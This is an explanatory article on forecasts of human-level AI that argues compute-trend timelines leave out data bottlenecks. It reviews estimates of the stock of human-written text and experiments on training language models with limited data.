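# Data and environment bottlenecks and unknown unknowns in forecasts of human-level AI

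## What forecasts based on computing trends leave out

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. The level that draws the most attention is loosely called human-level AI. Many of the best-known timelines are based on the growth of computing power. Forecasters estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, then extend the historical trend to find the year when computation reaches that amount. This calculation usually doesn't account separately for training data (the text, recordings and practice tasks from which an AI system learns). Some forecasters see this omission as a reason to expect later dates than their calculations give. Others reply that developers can get more out of existing data or manufacture new data, and that AI has lately improved faster than most people expected.

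### Reading a timeline

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years. The forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the 10th percentile, a 50% chance by the median and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put his 10th percentile at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, and the 90th is more than fifty years after it. In a distribution this lopsided, the most likely year normally comes before the median. The same was true of *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year, although the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median somewhat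 later by the time of publication.

The forecast date depends on the milestone as much as on the percentile. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Lifland's dates are for a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. One forecaster's median for a single milestone can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

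### From computing power to a date

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Most of that went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than the average English word. A model that reads "the capital of France is" thousands of times learns to expect "Paris" next.

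Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. For example, the model might write a function twenty times, and training would reinforce the versions that pass the tests. The model practises in an RL environment, such as a copy of a company's code with a command line for editing and running files. Each task needs an instruction and a grader, which is the procedure that scores the attempt.

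Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, and forecasters fold the saving into a single quantity. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a research institute that tracks such trends, defines it this way:

effective compute = training compute × gain in compute efficiency

If a company learns to filter its training text and can then match last year's performance with half the computation, it has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

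A compute-trend forecast works from that quantity in three steps. The standard example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the steps plainly.

1. Estimate the requirement. Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, among them the computing capacity of a human brain and the calculation that all animal brains performed over evolutionary history, and averaged them with more weight on the plausible ones. (Her formula for the cost of training also depends on how long the tasks are that the system must learn.)
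2. Project the growth. Spending on chips, the calculation that a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by some factor a year, and the product of those factors is the growth of effective compute.
3. Read off the date. The wait in years is the logarithm of (requirement ÷ present effective compute), divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

Suppose human-level AI requires twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, so reaching that level would take nearly 22 years, until the early 2040s. Later data put the growth at about 10.7 times a year, which shortens the wait to under 12 years and moves the date to about 2032. Cotra's full model used a spread of requirements and had its median around 2050, but it was similarly sensitive to the growth rate. Most of her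 error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was roughly 30 per cent a year, compared with a later estimate of 200 per cent.

Hans Moravec in 1988 and Ray Kurzweil around 2000 used an earlier version of this method, comparing the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second. Cotra instead used the compute needed to train a system like a brain. The AI Futures Project did not base the requirement on the brain. It extended a benchmark trend, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

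The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds an even simpler variant that extrapolates the speed-up engineers get from AI. Kokotajlo puts this speed-up at 2 times today and 20 times for the Automated Coder, and he thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and this calculation includes no term for data.

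### Where data enters the calculation

Forecasts based on computing trends still include data indirectly, through the growth rate of software progress. Epoch AI counts both better data and better algorithms as software progress, and suspects that data quality may account for most of the total. One reason is that the usual estimates look too large for algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not differ by nearly that much. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data.

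A rival explanation is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI cites one set of experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale. Epoch AI is not convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers. The numbers are also unreliable, since published estimates of software progress in pretraining range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

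The curve that forecasters extend already includes an unknown amount of past improvement in data. Extending it assumes that some source will keep providing improvement at the same rate after developers have cleaned the web and bought the obvious data collections. Lifland acknowledges this assumption in the AI Futures Model, which has no variable for data. He says the model implicitly treats any progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms.

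Suppose, hypothetically, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, with algorithms and data each contributing a factor of about 3.2, and that AI assistants then double the pace of algorithmic research. If data improves in proportion to algorithms, its pace doubles too, and efficiency grows a hundredfold a year. If data keeps its old pace, efficiency grows 32-fold. If data stops improving, growth returns to tenfold, because the faster algorithmic research only makes up for the lost data improvement. Growth could also exceed a hundredfold if AI systems learn to write and check good practice tasks faster than they discover algorithms. Lifland allows that assuming proportional improvement could err in either direction, but he guesses that a proper treatment of data would lengthen timelines a bit.

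Other forecasters also count better data as part of software progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes data quality in algorithmic progress, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* lists better data among the possible gains in training efficiency. Some forecasts leave out a data bottleneck deliberately. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, a trend forecast that does discuss data, says that finding enough may be challenging but "should be surmountable" with synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) and with images, sound and video. That judgement about supply needs its own evidence. Slower growth of compute is a separate reason for later dates, since Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its product.

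### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought, a research organisation that has examined whether data would slow AI's improvement of itself, uses this division and credits it to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means that developers need more of the kind of data they already have, such as more coding environments at the current level of difficulty. When quality is short, the data covers the right skills but does not demonstrate them well enough. For example, a developer may have plenty of worked mathematics but few expert step-by-step solutions to hard problems. When coverage is short, some skills are missing from the data. A collection of finished financial spreadsheets, however large, does not show how an analyst builds one.

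Effective compute best reflects the quantity of training data, because longer training runs tend to use more text. It reflects coverage poorly, because a model can gain several orders of magnitude in effective compute while its developer collects no data on, for example, how to operate factory machines. Gaps in coverage may also be missing from the benchmark trends that newer forecasts extend. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than extensions of METR's chart imply. Tasks that are easy to mark are also the easiest to turn into training environments, so benchmarks and training data probably leave out some of the same tasks. However, unreliable tools or vague instructions could also produce the gap Naam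 describes, so his comparison does not by itself show that missing data is the cause.

### Omitted factors, uncertain factors and unknown unknowns

Discussions of what a forecast leaves out tend to mix up three situations. In one, the forecaster knows about a factor but leaves it out of the model, as the AI Futures Project did with data. The forecaster can add a variable for it or adjust the result by hand.

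A forecast can also include a factor but leave out the uncertainty about its size. Cotra's model included algorithmic progress, but she warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the model for entering such quantities as single fixed values rather than ranges, which made the forecast more confident than the evidence allowed.

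An unknown unknown is an influence that the forecaster has not identified, including an unnoticed mistake in the model. Examples can only be given in hindsight, because an unknown unknown stops being one once somebody identifies it. The AI Futures Project has supplied two. Its April 2025 forecasting model assumed, without the group realising it, that each further gain in software would be no harder to achieve than the last. The group corrected this and also lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Together, these changes made the predicted date about two years later. The second mistake, which came to light in 2026, was that the model let AI systems benefit from new algorithms without allowing time to retrain them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues add that "there might be similar things we haven't thought of yet".

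Data scarcity is therefore a known factor of uncertain size that most models omit, rather than an unknown unknown. Lifland lists it separately from unknown limitations when he adjusts his model's output. Researchers can study data scarcity by counting text and running training experiments, whereas the case for a general allowance for surprises rests on how earlier forecasts went wrong. Those errors do not necessarily justify later dates. Cotra's largest error made her forecast too late, and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) finds most forecasts of the last eighteen months too slow. A forecaster who adds two years for data and two more for surprises also risks counting some of the delay twice, because some of those surprises may be about data.

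### When a shortage causes delay

A shortage delays a milestone only if nothing else can take the place of the scarce input. Economists have a formula for this. Write D for data, X for everything else that improves AI, and ρ for how easily one replaces the other:

progress = (½ D^ρ + ½ X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If D stays at 1 while X rises from 1 to 100, the effect on progress depends on how well X can replace D. If the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), progress rises to 50.5 and the shortage of D hardly matters. If they are complements, with ρ = −1, progress rises to just under 2 and stays below 2 however large X becomes. Early growth can still look healthy in the second case, since doubling X from 1 to 2 raises progress by a third. A smooth trend up to now is therefore weak evidence that no bottleneck lies ahead. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raises this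 possibility for sound judgement and alignment with the user's aims. If these complement technical skill and improve more slowly, the trend in engineers' speed-up could flatten before the Automated Coder arrives.

The recent history of text looks more like substitution. Forethought holds that AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than it would have with more high-quality web text, but that reinforcement learning made up the difference and maintained the overall pace. But reinforcement learning requires environments, tasks and graders, which somebody has to build, so the shortage partly shifted from text to these.

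Later evidence also shows no slowdown in overall progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outside readers cannot tell whether data was plentiful or other inputs made up for a shortage.

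## Measuring the supply of human text

Public text written by people is the easiest part of the data supply to count. The best-known count is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study for Epoch AI. They put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). They projected the stock of text, which grows slowly, and the size of training datasets, which has grown fast, and calculated when the two would be equal.

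### Counting the stock

The calculation starts from the web pages that search engines index:

stock = number of pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google does not publish a reliable page count, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of its index from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Repeating this for 100 words gave a median of 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values work out to roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which draws each quantity from a range, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130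 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The team made two adjustments to this raw stock to estimate the usable stock. They judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They then multiplied the filtered amount by about 3 to 5, because a model can learn from several passes over the same text. Keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and counting it four times gives about 410 trillion, which is above the headline estimate of 300 trillion but well inside its interval. The headline estimate therefore already includes repetition, and corresponds to only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

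The number of pages is the largest source of error in the estimate of the raw stock, and its growth is also uncertain. By the same word-counting method, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep publishing. Old pages may be disappearing as fast as new ones arrive (estimates of broken links run from 2% to 16% a year), or Google may be dropping pages it considers worthless. The team assumed growth of 0% to 10% a year. As a check, they estimated how much text internet users upload, which came to between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up all past years gives 3,100 trillion, but that includes private pages and messages, so it is only an upper bound on the indexed web.

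### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection extrapolates from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, whose training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate they would pass a quadrillion before 2030.

The other projection starts from compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Earlier experiments had found that a given amount of compute buys the best performance at around 20 tokens per parameter. Writing C for compute, N for parameters and D for tokens:

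C = 6 × N × D, and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20 × C / 6)

A developer with a hundred times more compute needs only ten times more text. The compute-based projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens, because chips, electricity and money limit compute growth. In the median estimate, the combined demand curve reaches the stock of human text in 2028, when a training run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

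For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives about 41 trillion tokens and a model of about 2 trillion parameters. Training on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times as much. (The study's higher figure of 5 × 10^28 FLOP corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens, where its curves cross.) If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs will reach the larger size in log 54 ÷ log 5, or about 2.5 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

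| Assumption changed | Compute at which the text runs out (FLOP) | Years after the 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| None (300 trillion tokens, 20 per parameter) | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 | 1.1 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 | 4.0 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.0 |
| Half of all compute goes to RL | 5.4 × 10^28 | 2.9 |
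| Compute grows threefold a year | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.6 |

Demand for training text grows exponentially, so a tenfold error in the estimated stock of human text moves the date it runs out by less than three years. The forecast is less sensitive to the size of the web than the wide intervals suggest. Decisions about how to train a model affect the date about as much as the size of the web does.

### Why real training runs depart from the formula

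Developers often "overtrain" small models, giving them more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. This makes training less efficient, but the finished model costs less to run. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly 11 times the recommended ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the most profitable amount of overtraining ranges from almost none to a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027, and a hundredfold by 2025. No disclosed dataset came near 300 trillion tokens in 2025, so at least the hundredfold case does not describe large models with published figures.

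The rule also comes from dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Most large open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are now sparse. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model in that series has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training took around 10^25 FLOP, counting only the active parameters. For a dense model with the same compute budget, the rule gives fewer than 6 trillion tokens.

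If a developer kept DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters while scaling up, it would use 300 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, far below the 2.7 × 10^28 in the example. But a developer with more compute could instead activate more parameters per token and keep the dataset the same size. DeepSeek's model was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly the ratio in the old rule. The formula doesn't specify whether to count active or total parameters, so sparsity makes it much harder to predict how much compute training will use when the text runs out.

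Reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, delays the point at which training uses up the stock of text, because it spends compute on attempting tasks rather than reading text. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that pretraining occupied 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, while its main RL run occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks. RL took at least 1.7 times as much chip time, although chip time is only a rough guide to FLOP. If RL takes a constant share of compute, the delay is small, as the table shows. If RL takes most of the growth in compute, pretraining stays about the same size and the demand for text may never reach the stock.

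### From the 2022 forecast to the 2024 one

In an earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?*, the researchers (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) had forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality language data much sooner, around 2024. Extending past dataset growth gave a median of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The compute-based projection gave early 2024, with an interval from early 2023 to early 2025. Low-quality text would last until 2032 on one projection and 2040 on the other.

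The 2022 count treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of selected web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments by other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than the curated collections. Because the web is much larger, this raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments on repeated text raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Villalobos and colleagues explain that these findings together moved the projected date to 2028, outside both of the earlier 90% intervals.

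The forecast of demand held up better than the forecast of supply. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the entire high-quality stock in the 2022 count. This was possible because developers had learned to use text that the count left out. The forecast's intervals were too narrow because they reflected uncertainty about quantities and growth rates, but not about whether "high-quality" was defined correctly. However, the 2022 paper described its assumption of no major innovation as unrealistic. Its overall estimate, from a poll of Epoch AI staff, was only a 20% chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data at 10%.

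A single revision doesn't show that the next one will also make text last longer. There is some reason to expect it, because methods of stretching data become more valuable as text gets scarcer. But the gain from better filtering is limited. If 10% to 40% of web text is usable now, making all of it usable would multiply the stock by 2.5 to 10. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text would then last one to three years longer.

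### Dataset sizes disclosed by late 2026

Most of the counts below come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open-weight models last updated in February 2026. The DeepSeek and Beam counts come from their technical reports, and the Kimi K2 count also appears in its developer's report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter |
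|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 17 | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 235B | May 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 40 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 49 | 670 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 1,020 |

Some recent models used much less data. The training stages listed in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) add up to about 8 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 used far more. Its developer built it by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 30 trillion, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the added data included other media as well as text.

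Datasets in this group have stopped growing at the historical rate. At that rate, 2.4 times a year, they would have grown from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 90 trillion by late 2026. The largest in the table, from April 2025, has 40 trillion. The slowdown may mean that good text has become harder to find, that open-weight developers have smaller budgets, or that they now prefer to spend on RL. The makers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not report their dataset sizes, and the biggest runs at such companies could have used much larger datasets than these. If growth resumed at the old rate from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, datasets would reach 300 trillion in two and a half years, around the end of 2028.

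Token counts also overstate how much human writing a model was trained on. More than 8 trillion tokens of the data prepared for Trinity Large were synthetic, and the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Different developers also draw on the same sources. About 70% of the corpus described in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nemotron, a data collection from Nvidia. Counts vary with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers tested.

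Beam's developers give unusually full figures on repetition. They trained the model on 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, for an average of 1.73 passes. Code averaged 2.3 passes, scientific and technical text 2.1, and web text in languages other than English 0.7. The developers repeated some sources partly to have enough tokens for the training run and partly to train the model more on valuable material. So the kinds of text they most wanted were already scarce enough to repeat while they still had other text to spare.

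### Newer evidence on the stock

Later work provides partial checks on the 2024 estimate but no new total. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl as holding more than 300 billion pages, likely over 100 trillion tokens, and adding 3 to 5 billion pages a month. The token figure is consistent with Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 130 trillion for the archive. The monthly additions are a poor measure of new writing because crawlers return to the same addresses. In 2024 the archive had about 250 billion pages but only 75 billion unique addresses.

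The share of text worth keeping is harder to check. FineWeb, a public dataset drawn from Common Crawl, has over 15 trillion tokens of cleaned English text, according to *ExPe* (2025), which used part of it in experiments. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so FineWeb keeps roughly a quarter of the English text, which is within the assumed 10% to 40%.

Beam's figures suggest a lower usable share. Its developers began with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. At 7,000 bytes a page, those would hold about 170 trillion tokens. The final mixture had about 7 trillion distinct tokens of general web text and about 2 trillion more from technical web pages, together between 5% and 6% of the 170 trillion. This probably underestimates the usable share, because the developers also removed near-copies and didn't need to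 keep every acceptable page for a run of 24 trillion tokens.

Beam also shows how much the count depends on the filter. Standard web filters would have removed 1.8 trillion tokens of the technical text that Beam's developers kept, or 13% of their distinct data.

Machine-written pages also make the supply of human text harder to measure. Villalobos and colleagues left AI-generated text out of their model of how the web grows, but crawlers collect it along with everything else. DeepSeek's developers filter out mass-produced and templated pages, and *GLM-5* (2026) excludes AI-generated text from its mathematics and science data. As machines write more of the web, developers have to discard more of it to find human text, and growth in the number of pages becomes a less reliable indicator of how much human text exists.

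### Text that developers cannot freely use

The 300 trillion figure includes copyrighted text and text from sites whose owners refuse access. Strict licensing requirements would make it far smaller. The Common Pile replaced the Pile, a popular training dataset that went offline. It contains 8 terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, or about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Four passes over it would provide enough data for a compute-optimal training run of only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Single-language collections are smaller still. *The German Commons* (2025) assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text after filtering out about half of its source text.

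Companies can also pay for access to text. In 2024 Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text* reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. Such licensing gives them access to existing text and may improve the quality of their data. Commissioning new text on the scale of the web would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

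Private writing is a larger source of text. The team estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. With the indexed web, the total could reach 3 quadrillion, which would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The team doubted that developers would get much of the private text, because using people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and invite lawsuits, the writing is probably worse on average than web text, and it is split among rival companies.

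Images and video could add more data, but there is no settled rate for converting them into tokens. One estimate is that an image holds as much information as about three text tokens, while image-processing models often use hundreds of tokens per image. The paper uses 30 as a middle value for each image and each second of video, which gives 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. The video figure looks too low given the paper's own inputs. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube every year, so ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second come to 300 trillion tokens, three times the YouTube total that the paper uses. Cameras could also record vastly more if anyone wanted the footage. The conversion rate doesn't show whether image and video data would help a language model as much as the same number of text tokens.

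### What more text would buy

A stock estimate gives the amount of text left, but not how much a model would improve by training on it. Villalobos and colleagues use a relation in which a compute-optimal model's reducible loss, the part of its error in predicting text that more training can remove, is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Going from 41 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, with 54 times the compute, would cut this loss by about 45%. That is a large gain in prediction, but the formula does not show whether the model could then manage a software project or do an accountant's job.

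Running out of text would not immediately end progress in pretraining, because a developer could keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and train ever larger models on it. In a simplified model by Villalobos and colleagues, this yields gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but requires between a hundred and a thousand times more compute. Progress would slow over another three to six years and then level off. They expected synthetic data, other media or more efficient learning to relieve the shortage before that happened.

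The calculation also measures the quantity of text but not the range of skills it covers. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which skills are economically valuable or which data would teach them. Training examples for some kinds of work could therefore run short long before 2028, even with most of the 300 trillion tokens still unused.

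## Training experiments with limited data

A fixed stock of text lasts longer if a model can learn more from each token. Researchers study this by giving models too little text and changing the training method. They measure the loss on text the model has not seen and often convert an improvement into a data multiple. A method has a multiple of 2 if the ordinary method would need twice as much text to reach the same loss.

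### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to stretch a collection is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 8.7 billion parameters. Some models read fresh web text throughout, while others read a smaller collection several times. The team's formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

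D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant the team fitted to its results. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. If that fraction were 75%, five passes would be worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 passes over fresh text. The exponential is a smooth approximation of such sums.

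The fitted value of R* was 15.39, which means that text loses only about 6% of its value with each repeat. For four passes, R is 3:

D′ = U × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))) ≈ 3.7U

Sixteen passes over U distinct tokens are worth about as much as one pass over 10.6U distinct tokens, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.4U. The largest direct comparison used two 8.7-billion-parameter models. One was trained on 178 billion distinct tokens and the other on 44 billion tokens repeated for four passes, which resulted in a 0.5% higher loss. Models with 4.2 billion parameters scored about the same on 19 language tasks whether they were trained on distinct text or on up to four passes over a smaller set. Replacing half of their text with Python code did not lower those scores. The team inferred that a developer could double a collection of text by adding code, train on it for four passes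 and do as well as with eight times as much text.

The 2023 formula has a gap, which the team acknowledged. Too many passes cause overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula lets the value of repetition fall to zero but never below it, and the team left out runs in which extra passes had done harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. The 2023 formula predicted too low a loss at high repeat counts, especially for models that were large relative to their data. They therefore added a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest version is

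penalty = P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model or the number of repeats doubles the penalty, and doubling the text halves it. The fullest version of their formula leads to different advice. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula recommends a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both, and theirs predicted new text better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 compared with 19.3.

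R* may not be a constant at all. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted it separately across models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and datasets of 30 million to 30 billion tokens. They found that

R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

with K another fitted constant. The two effects of model size almost cancel, which leaves R* roughly proportional to U^−0.42. Ten times more distinct text then reduces R* by a factor of about 2.6. For Muennighoff and colleagues' run on 44 billion tokens, this formula values four passes at 2.7U instead of 3.7U.

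At 100 trillion distinct tokens, the same formula would give an R* of about 0.1, meaning that endless repetition would add only a tenth to the value of the text. This result is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because it extrapolates to 3,000 times the largest dataset in the fit and the 95% interval for the first exponent is wide, from −0.71 to −0.15. But it does cast doubt on the adjustment for repetition in the 300-trillion-token supply estimate. If repetition added almost nothing at that scale, the usable stock would be closer to the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens on which that estimate is based. With compute growing fivefold a year, a stock a quarter of the size would run out about 1.7 years earlier.

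### Spending more compute on the same text

If compute keeps growing and the supply of text does not, developers can justify training methods that would waste compute today. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss obtainable from 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. Their baseline, the standard recipe with the number of passes and model size tuned, reached a loss of 3.75. Larger models and further passes then made the loss worse.

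The team first changed the weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which discourages memorising. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best values for these models were between 0.8 and 3.2. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the team's fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

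The second change was to use an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The team trained each model on the same text, but with a different random start and data order. They then fitted curves to estimate the limit as the number and size of the models grow, and got 3.17. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

The figure of 5.17 is for a limiting case that nobody can train. The best ensemble the team built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiple of 3.75, and the best single model had 2.09. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every request. The team reduced the compute needed by distillation, which here meant training one small model on the original text and text that an ensemble had generated. A distilled model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement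 from an ensemble of eight.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the finished model, but not the compute needed to train the ensemble. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on a single pass over 200 million tokens has 10 million parameters and needs about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters, with around 16 passes each, needs about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 11,000 times as much. For 100 trillion distinct tokens, the single pass would need 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the same ratio would put the ensemble above 3 × 10^31. Even if compute grew fivefold a year, it would take almost six years to grow from the first figure to the second. Some of the gain may be possible with much less compute, but a developer who runs short of text could not get the full gain at once.

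Some of the later work found gains that took less compute. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%, with no extra compute per training step. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started from models that already had strong weight decay and trained them on each passage both intact and with random words hidden. Loss fell at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For collections of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, though it requires processing every batch twice.

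### Diffusion models and the choice of baseline

Nearly all large language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random places in a passage. Each pass over the text hides different tokens, so the model's task changes somewhat each time. When models read their text only once, masked diffusion models need up to 16 times more compute to perform as well as autoregressive ones.

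For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 passes and then got worse. The diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and reached a lower loss. In the 2023 formula, the diffusion result corresponds to an R* of about 500 instead of 15, which would make 100 passes over the same text about as useful as one pass over 91 times as much distinct text.

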